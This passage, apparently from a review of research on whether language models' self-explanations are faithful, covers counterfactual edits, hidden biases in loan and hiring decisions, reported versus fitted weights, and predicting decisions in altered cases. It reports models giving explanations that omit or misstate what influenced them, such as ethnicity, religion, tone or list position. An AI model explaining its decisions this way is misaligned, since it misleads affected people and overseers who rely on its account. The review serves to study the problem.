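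One of the stereotype questions describes a rich man and a low-income man who have volunteered at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question asks who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o cited what the men were doing in every explanation, although this had almost no effect on its answers (a CE of 0.03). It never cited their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). When the researchers removed wealth from the question, both GPT models frequently picked the man who asked for help. Both had explained their refusal to choose by citing the question's ambiguity, but the question is no less ambiguous without the wealth. Matton and colleagues suggest that the refusal came from safety training, which teaches models not to answer potentially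 harmful questions.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, even though it cited wealth in only 2% of its explanations and wealth had about three-quarters as much effect as what the men were doing. The question has only three concepts, so a model can get a high correlation by always citing the most influential one. Matton and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of safety training. They think GPT-3.5's omissions may be more harmful, despite its higher score. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not make the explanations more faithful, and in some cases made them less faithful.

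An edit shows that the men's wealth made a difference, but not how. Wealth may have stopped the model from treating their behaviour as evidence, rather than counting for or against either man, much as a threat can stop a promise from counting. In that case, the model's statement that the evidence did not settle the question could be true and still leave out why.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar omission in a medical question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but the model never cited it. It cited her vital signs in every explanation and her refusal of treatment in 96%, although their effects were only 0.07 and 0.10.

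The model may still have used her vital signs despite these low effects. In the medical questions, the researchers removed one concept at a time, but several facts about a patient often point to the same diagnosis. If any one of them is enough, removing another changes nothing. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who has either a clean repayment record or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so an explanation that truthfully cited both would look unfaithful. Keeling's disjunctive cases have the same structure. Matton and colleagues accept that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several at once. This problem doesn't affect findings that an explanation left out an influential factor, because if removing her mental status alone changes the answers, it must have affected them.

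### Influences that models rarely mention

An auditor looking for omissions does not know in advance which factors to edit. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated justifications. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

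They tested seven models, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4, on screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested factors that might influence a decision. Another language model then wrote pairs of applications that differed in one factor. The model under test wrote out its reasoning for each version and accepted or rejected the applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

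1. Among the pairs in which the decision flips, significantly more flips go in one direction than in the other, after a correction for the number of factors tested.
2. The model cites the factor as a justification in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

The first condition is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It ignores pairs in which both versions get the same decision. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they do not by themselves produce a significant result. For the same reason, the test misses a factor that helps some applicants and harms equally many others. CE is unsigned, so it would register such a factor.

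Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unverbalized biases across the seven models. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race and ethnicity effects all favoured minority applicants. Some models approved more loans for applicants who wrote formally or in fluent English, and one preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

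The effects are small, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. A typical one changes the outcome, on balance, for about 34 in 1,000 applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because their strict statistical rules suppress borderline findings. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but selecting only significant results tends to inflate the estimated sizes of those that remain. For 17 of the 52 biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, which is odd for effects that passed such a strict test. The researchers probably computed the intervals with a method for independent samples, which ignores the pairing and usually makes the intervals too wide.

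### One debt, two weighings

One of these biases concerns religion. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Both had the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither answer mentioned religion.

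A loan officer who saw only one of these answers would probably find it convincing. But the financial facts were identical, so they cannot explain why the debt was decisive in one case and outweighed in the other. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Religion changed how much the debt counted, as an attenuator does. "Outweighed" would then be an accurate description that leaves out why the debt weighed less.
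- Religion affected the decision in some other way, and the model described the debt to fit the result.
- Religion had no effect on this application, which was so close to the borderline that the model could have gone either way. The model gave only one answer to each version, and the program that picks its words does so partly at random.

The larger sample helps with the third possibility. Over 2,500 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the individual flips probably were. The reported p-value implies that the decision flipped in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it.

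This affects how to read the 30% threshold. Suppose religion caused the surplus of about 90 flips and the rest were random. A candid model that cited religion only when it made the difference would cite it in about 26% of the flipped pairs, and its bias would still count as unverbalized because that is below 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of them, about half as often. This is still evidence that it left religion out, but weaker evidence than the label "unverbalized" suggests.

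The evidence is much stronger for ethnicity. The same model approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and the p-value implies about 120 flips in their favour against 30 the other way. By the same reasoning, candid explanations would have cited ethnicity in about 60% of the flipped pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4's did so in only 1.7%. One applicant, a janitor, reported an income of $156,564. When he described himself as Caucasian, the model called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When he described himself as African American, it called the income strong and approved the loan.

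An applicant's tone had a similar effect on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. When an applicant with a good credit score asked in casual language for a loan to pay for a holiday, the model called the purpose a "significant red flag" and rejected him. When he asked in formal language, it approved the loan and wrote that his financial strength "significantly outweighs" the concern. Among the pairs of applications where tone changed the decision, the model cited tone in only 2.4%.

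### How often models mention what influenced them

Models cite many other factors. Arcuschin and colleagues examined 1,185 combinations of a factor and a model in which some decisions flipped. In 55.5% of these, the model cited the factor in more than half of the flipped pairs, and in 25.3% it cited the factor in no more than a tenth. Few combinations fell near the 30% threshold, so a slightly different threshold would have given similar results.

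Some factors that models cited openly had much larger effects. An address in the employer's city, rather than in a distant country, raised a job applicant's chances by 20 percentage points, and the model cited location in every pair where its decision flipped. Proficiency in English raised them by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. The search discards factors like these, which is one reason the biases it reports are small. The results are therefore compatible with explanations that name the main considerations correctly and omit several minor ones, though a minor consideration can still decide a close case.

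Whether a model cites a factor can also depend on the task. English proficiency was an unverbalized bias in loan decisions for three models, but a model also tested on hiring cited it there. An auditor who finds that a model cites a factor in one setting cannot assume that it will do so in another.

A model also counts as having cited a factor even if it only dismisses the factor as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a factor did shift the decision, the remark is false, but the search still discards the factor as though the model had disclosed its influence. An explanation can therefore mention everything that mattered and still misstate what influenced the decision.

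Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the language model that judges whether an explanation cites a factor mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a citation. That judge agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample of 100 explanations, and most of its errors were of this kind. The method is therefore more likely to miss an undisclosed factor than to report a disclosed one as undisclosed.

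### Whether such tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise several objections to such tests besides the variation between runs. One is that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to result from real introspection. This may be a reason to expect unfaithful explanations, but it isn't an objection to testing for them, because an edit shows whether an explanation agrees with the model's behaviour, whatever produced the explanation.

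Another objection is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that such requests affect how accurately models answer. Reasoning before answering may also change the decision. In their study of hidden biases, Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 percentage points, while Karvonen and Marks (2025) had found effects of 6 to 12 points on the same set of résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning before answering, which Karvonen and Marks found reduces bias.

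This does not undermine the comparisons within each study. Arcuschin and colleagues and Matton and colleagues both asked for reasoning with the original and the edited versions, and took the decision and the explanation from the same response, so the request alone could not have caused the difference between versions. But the results apply only to decisions made with such a request. If a bank runs its model without asking for reasons, a test with explanations could underestimate how much an applicant's name matters. The bank could avoid this by asking for reasons only after the model has decided, and comparing them with how edits to the original application change the decision.

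Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that edited inputs may read unnaturally or contain hidden patterns that affect the model. This is a serious problem for some considerations. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check whether each pair of inputs differed only in the intended factor, and discarded 235 of 556 factors. Pairs meant to vary a school's prestige often changed the level of the degree as well. Pairs meant to vary seniority replaced an executive's job with a junior analyst's job in another field. Income and debt ratio caused almost no trouble, because they could be varied by changing a single number.

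Edits are easiest with names, pronouns and numbers. They are hardest with considerations such as experience or seniority, which are tied to many other facts, and explanations of hiring decisions rely heavily on these. It is therefore much easier to show that a model failed to mention the effect of an applicant's gender than to show that the experience it cited made no difference. Loan decisions are easier to test because many of the relevant facts are figures on a form.

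Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations partly by whether they help people make decisions. A doctor, for example, could treat a model's explanation as an argument and check it against the evidence, and a loan officer could often do the same. This works when the reader can assess the argument independently, but it would not help a rejected applicant, who needs to know what affected the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on a way to tell which explanations are faithful.

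## Whether reported weights match the weights that fit the choices

A model can name every consideration that influenced its decision and still be wrong about how much each one counted. Researchers check this by comparing the model's reported weights, which are how much importance it says it gave to each attribute of the options, with its decision weights, which researchers estimate from a large number of its choices.

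### Recovering weights from choices

Researchers describe each option by a few attributes. They assume that the model scores each option by a weighted sum of its attributes and tends to choose the option with the higher score. For choices between an option A and an option B, they then fit this equation:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here p is the probability that the model chooses A, each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when the model is equally likely to choose either option and positive when it favours A. This procedure, logistic regression, finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Some researchers add a constant to capture any tendency to choose whichever option comes first.

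Suppose a bank can afford one more loan and asks its model to choose between two applicants. Across all applicants, the share of past payments made on time ranges from 60% to 100%, and debt ranges from 10% to 50% of income. The bank runs the model on several hundred pairs and expresses each difference as a fraction of the attribute's range. The regression gives the repayment record a weight of 4 and debt a weight of −2. In one pair, applicant A made 95% of her payments on time and owes 44% of her income, while applicant B made 75% of his on time and owes 20%. Her record is better by 0.5 of the range and her debt is higher by 0.6, so the log-odds of choosing her are 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the model should choose her about 69% of the time.

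In this choice, the record contributes 2.0 in A's favour and the debt contributes 1.2 against her, so the statement "the record outweighed the debt" would be accurate. If she had made only 85% of her payments on time, the record would contribute 1.0 and the debt would outweigh it, even though the record would still have the larger weight. Researchers therefore have to check a statement about one decision against the contributions in that decision, and a statement about general priorities against the weights.

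The equation is the additive model that Keeling criticises, with randomness added. A good fit to the choices does not show that the AI weighed anything.

### Range and scale

The weight of −2 for debt is the effect of moving from the lowest debt, 10% of income, to the highest, 50%. If the applicants' debts had ranged from 10% to 130%, a range three times as wide, the same model would have a weight of −6 for debt, and debt would have a larger weight than the repayment record. So "I care more about the record than about debt" is incomplete unless it is clear which records and debts the model is comparing.

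The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the model chooses the option with the higher score. Doubling all the weights never changes which option scores higher, but in the example it would raise the chance of choosing A from 69% to 83%. If a model always chooses the option with the higher score, any positive multiple of its weights fits its choices equally well. A model that reports its weights on a scale from −100 to 100 also has no way to match them to the regression's scale. Researchers therefore compare ratios or correlations, which stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number.

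Money is a convenient unit for such ratios. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted weights to models' choices and converted them into Hong Kong dollars. If, say, a view adds 0.6 to the log-odds and every extra HK$100 in price subtracts 0.3, the view is worth HK$200 to the model. The models generally valued a view less than people had in an earlier study. Claims stated in money are also easier to check. If a model says it would pay HK$500 for a view, researchers can compare that figure with the ratio of its decision weights without choosing a range or a scale.

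### How well people report their own weights

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with theories about what would plausibly matter, so their reports are accurate only when those theories happen to be right. In policy-capturing studies, researchers estimated weights from a person's repeated judgments and compared them with the weights the person reported. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty (1992) for the conclusion that people's insight into their own weights is real but partial, and depends on how researchers measure it.

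More recent results are more favourable to people's self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged it, because they assumed that everyone decides by a weighted sum. Many people take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, and only 40% of participants in the new studies used the full weighted sum.

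Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including models of shortcuts, and correlated the fitted weights with the reported ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations still averaged 0.75 and 0.82. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

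Participants could have given accurate reports by noticing patterns in their own choices. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for working out the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices did not reveal. But the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do in daily life. The participants also knew less about how they had combined the attributes than about how much each one had counted. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

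Chen and colleagues used an existing dataset in which 1,396 people said how important they found seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality and safety. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. If their stated priorities matched the weights they used, people who said they cared more about factuality should have rewarded it more in their ratings.

Whether people's reported weights matched the weights that fit their choices depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. One method used simple features of the text, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. With this method, when an attribute increased by one standard deviation, people who gave it one standard deviation more priority raised their scores by only 0.08 points more on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead used other participants'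 opinions of how well each model did on the attribute, the figure rose to 0.93 points. A person's report can therefore look wrong because the researchers measured something other than what she meant. The same could happen to a model that says it valued an applicant's "experience" when the researchers have measured only years of employment.

The survey also left out length, the feature most strongly associated with the ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. People's priorities among the seven broad attributes did not predict how much they favored longer answers, but their specific written requests for shorter or longer answers did, even when those requests came from earlier conversations.

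Weights for individual people were very hard to estimate because most people had only about six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of the conversations, the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.02. However much insight people had, they could not have reported weights that matched such unreliable estimates. A fair test needs many choices from each person or model.

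### Teaching a model new preferences

Researchers can give a language model new preferences and then ask about them, which would be very difficult with people. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They used 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes. The researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

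The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. These examples showed the options and the choice, but never the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate its decision weights. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models further pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told the models not to state a choice and averaged ten reports for each character.

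Under this design, a model could not work out its weights from its earlier choices, because it did not see those choices when it reported. It also could not rely on common sense, because the weights were random. But a model might have kept some of its ordinary preferences despite the fine-tuning, and common sense could have helped it report those. The researchers therefore also asked the original models for weights and compared their answers with the fine-tuned models' decision weights.

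In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

A third experiment tested whether this training helped with preferences that nobody had taught the models. The researchers had each model make 100 choices for each of 100 new characters. The models had to rely on their existing ideas about, for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table shows the correlation between reported weights and decision weights in all three experiments.

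| Preferences and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

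The jump from about zero to about 0.5 is the most important result. Fine-tuning on choices alone taught the models to report weights they had never seen and that the original models could not guess. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the reports come from the process that makes the decisions.

### What a correlation of 0.54 leaves unexplained

GPT-4o's reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in its decision weights, calculated by squaring the correlation between the two. After training on correct reports, they account for about 55%, which still leaves about 45% unexplained.

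If both sets of weights were normally distributed around zero, then at a correlation of 0.54 the model's reports would be right about 68% of the time on whether an attribute counted for or against an option, compared with 50% for guessing. They would be right equally often on which of two attributes had the higher weight, so a user who asked whether ceiling height counted more in a condo's favour than floor area would get the wrong answer almost one time in three. At a correlation of 0.75, the reports would be right about 77% of the time.

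Estimation error accounts for some of the unexplained variation. The researchers estimated five weights from only 50 choices, and any error in those estimates lowers the correlation. Even if GPT-4o had reported the original random weights perfectly, its reports would have had a correlation of only 0.84 with the decision weights. The correlation between reported and decision weights also pools 500 attributes, so it does not show whether the reports were about equally accurate for all characters or much more accurate for some than for others.

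The improvement from training is harder to interpret. The prompt asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute, on a scale that included negative numbers. For a buyer who hates noise, a model might write 80 to mean that noise matters a lot, or −80 to mean that it counts against a condo. Only −80 would agree with the regression. The correct reports used in training would teach a model this convention, so its score could rise even if it had no more information about how it decides. Training may well have improved both, but a single correlation can't separate the two effects.

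Common sense may also explain some of the accuracy in the third experiment. The models' existing preferences were presumably fairly ordinary, so a model could report many of them correctly by thinking about what most people like. Common sense is less likely to explain the improvement, because training on reports of random weights would not have rewarded sensible answers.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models' correlations are close to the highest found in people, which they give as about 0.80. That figure averages correlations calculated separately for each person, and many of those people used a single attribute. Morris and colleagues also pooled the data across people and attributes, which is closer to the method used for the models, and got standardized coefficients of 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. On that comparison, the trained models did about as well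 as people, and the untrained models were at or below the bottom of the human range. But the people had received no training on correct reports.

### Naming the most important attribute

Most stated weighings contain no numbers and only say what counted most. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested statements of this kind in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and to name the single most important attribute. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was ever better on every attribute.

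The researchers used four fairly small models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100, where it correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices. A rule that gave all four attributes the same weight was about 11% less accurate, so the models treated some attributes as more important than others. But the attribute a model named had the largest fitted contribution in only 61.0% of cases.

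That figure understates the agreement. Freedman and Toni looked for the largest contribution in favour of the option the regression predicted. In about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option, so a sensible reason for its choice could not match. If models always named an attribute that favoured their choice, the match in the remaining cases was about 76%.

Many of the other mismatches were close calls. In a further analysis, the researchers compared the attribute the model named with the one that, under the fitted weights, contributed most in favour of the option it chose. They sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions. The named attribute differed from the fitted one in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and in 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps. The models were therefore usually right about what mattered most when one attribute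 clearly dominated, but they were much less reliable in close decisions, where people may most want to know what decided the choice.

When the attribute a model named differed from the fitted one, the named attribute often mattered, but the fitted one, which the model could also have named, usually mattered more. Freedman and Toni took 314 such cases and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%.

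In three of the four model families, reported weights matched the fitted weights more closely when the model reasoned before answering. For GPT-5-nano's choices between policies, the match rose from 55% to 75%. Ministral's match fell in all three kinds of decision, but its reasoning and non-reasoning versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not have caused the drop.

When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of its packaging, the models named it as the most important attribute in only 0.3% of cases. It rarely had the largest fitted contribution either. This is reassuring, but the models hardly used the attribute being tested. A harder test would use an attribute that affects decisions but would sound odd as a reason.

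*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found such an attribute in hotel recommendations. It compared how often models mentioned each attribute in 35,223 reasons with how much the attribute affected their choices. The rank correlation between the two was positive for every model, from 0.59 to 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total importance and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% and also rarely appeared. Brand, by contrast, accounted for only 2.0% of the importance but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons.

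We would expect these errors if models explained their choices with theories about what ought to matter, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Brand, unlike being first in the list, is a respectable reason for choosing a hotel. The number of reviews fits this explanation less well, since a traveller could reasonably cite it.

### General priorities and particular choices

Researchers also ask models about their values in general, without describing a decision, and compare the answers (stated preferences) with the preferences they infer from the models' choices in particular situations (revealed preferences). In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, with several specific scenarios for each, and measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The average difference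 was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of scenarios would score 0.37.

Some of these differences are not contradictions. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the stated principle, but someone who weighs lives consistently could give all three answers. If a death caused by swerving counts three times as much as a death the driver fails to prevent, swerving into one person counts as 3 deaths against 5, and swerving into two counts as 6 against 5.

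Another example is harder to defend. The model said that people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing partners. When it played a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women over the one with the higher income. When it played Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's, it chose the higher-earning man over the more attractive one. The trade-off was identical, so the size of the stakes cannot explain the change.

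Gu and colleagues left a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what difference such answers make. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each won. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. They did this with three combinations of rules:

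- When models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models.
- When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, but not to the dilemmas, the correlation rose markedly. For Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
- When models could give neutral answers to both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

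The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 probably happened because a model with no real preference between two values still has to pick one when neutral answers are not allowed, and these arbitrary picks add noise to its stated ranking. But the higher figure covers only the priorities that a model was willing to state. The models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the general questions, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers from the rankings.

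The correlation fell to zero for a different reason. Many models gave neutral answers to so many dilemmas that few choices were left for ranking the values. A correlation near zero is then little evidence of whether the models described their priorities correctly. Two researchers could therefore test the same model on the same values and reach opposite conclusions about its self-knowledge, only because one let it answer "depends" about the dilemmas.

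Whether the correlation rose with models' general capability also depended on the rules for answering. Among the 16 models with a score on a standard capability index, more capable models had higher correlations when only the general questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). When models had to pick a side on every question, the correlation had no clear relation to capability.

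Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its prompt before it faced the dilemmas. This raised the correlation for a few models, such as Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it for many others, including the Claude models. They mention earlier work in which the same approach helped more with three values than with six, so a ranking of 16 may be too long for a model to apply. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a model already follows its stated ranking as it would a set of instructions.

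"Depends" may often be the most accurate answer to a general question about values. Asking whether truthfulness matters more than privacy leaves out how serious the lie is and how sensitive the information is, just as asking whether debt matters more than repayment history leaves out the range of debts and repayment records being compared. If holism about reasons is right, the weight of each value can also change with the rest of the situation, so no single ranking would describe the model's decisions, even if the model could report exactly how it made them. A loan officer who wants to check a model's priorities would do better to ask how much extra debt a clean repayment record can offset for applicants like the bank's own, and compare the answer with the model's choices.

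## Whether the explanation predicts decisions in altered cases

An explanation of one decision also implies how the model would decide some other cases. If the applicant's repayment record outweighed her debt, the model should still approve her if she had less debt or a better record, and should refuse her if she had enough extra debt. Researchers can therefore score an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model's decisions in altered cases.

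Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a predictor sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also sees the output and has to predict what it would be for an altered input. Counterfactual simulation suits stated weighings better, because a statement like "the record counted for more" reveals the original decision, which the predictor is supposed to work out in forward simulation. It also penalises vague explanations such as "I considered everything carefully", which might be true but would not help anybody predict the decision in an altered case.

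### Predictions with and without the explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used seven datasets. In six of them, the models predicted things like whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The test had four steps:

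1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. In a separate conversation, it answers a similar question. Outside the moral dilemmas, this is a case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the similar question.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.

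The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors. An explanation can add little if the predictor is already right most of the time, so they divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the model Qwen3 32B, the predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. They gained 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, a normalised gain of 35.6%. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made the predictors less accurate.

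Explanations from all 18 models helped predict their decisions in altered cases, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did not always do better. Within the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose steadily with size, from 11.0% to 35.6%. But across all models, the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%. The paper suggests that size matters only up to a modest level of capability. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

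The normalised gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The dilemmas, which are about whose life counts for more, seem to call for more weighing than the other tasks, yet the explanations were least useful there.

Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with it. The two most accurate predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their normalised gain was also smaller, at about 24% compared with 33% to 36%, so a more capable predictor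 might gain even less.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which both people and language models made the predictions. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the results were also positive.

### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model in question. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

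| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than substitutes from other models did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the useful information was not specific to the model being predicted. A loan officer trying to predict one model's decisions would get most of the same benefit by asking an unrelated model why somebody might approve the applicant.

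The paper attributes the remaining difference to privileged access, meaning information about a model's own states that nobody could recover from the input alone. A simpler possibility is that the model has general opinions, for example that short tenure makes employees leave, which shape both its answers and its explanations. Its explanations would then fit its answers better than another model's would, even if it had no information about how it reached any particular answer.

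### Explanations that mislead

The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models with reported figures, and the small models Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B had the highest rates. The label is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition does not require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation.

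A model that answers inconsistently is also hard to predict, however good its explanations are. The researchers estimated how much this mattered by sampling many answers from two models. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B, about twice the actual gain, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, about two and a half times the actual gain. Most of the shortfall therefore had causes other than inconsistency.

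On the income and breast cancer tasks, models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used ordinary, relevant facts than how they used socially sensitive ones. When the task was to predict income, altering a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but altering race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer cases, altering radiation therapy had the largest effect, raising the rate of such explanations by 83%. The hidden effects of gender and ethnicity in hiring and lending might suggest that models conceal socially sensitive influences, but concealment does not seem to explain these results.

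### Behaviour that nobody expected

The results were worse when researchers went beyond tidy lists of features. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search other models' responses for unexpected behaviour, mostly in conversations with real users, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Given the original prompt, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. That reasoning suggests the show's position in the list wouldn't matter, but the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses when it came first and in only 4 of 30 when it came last.

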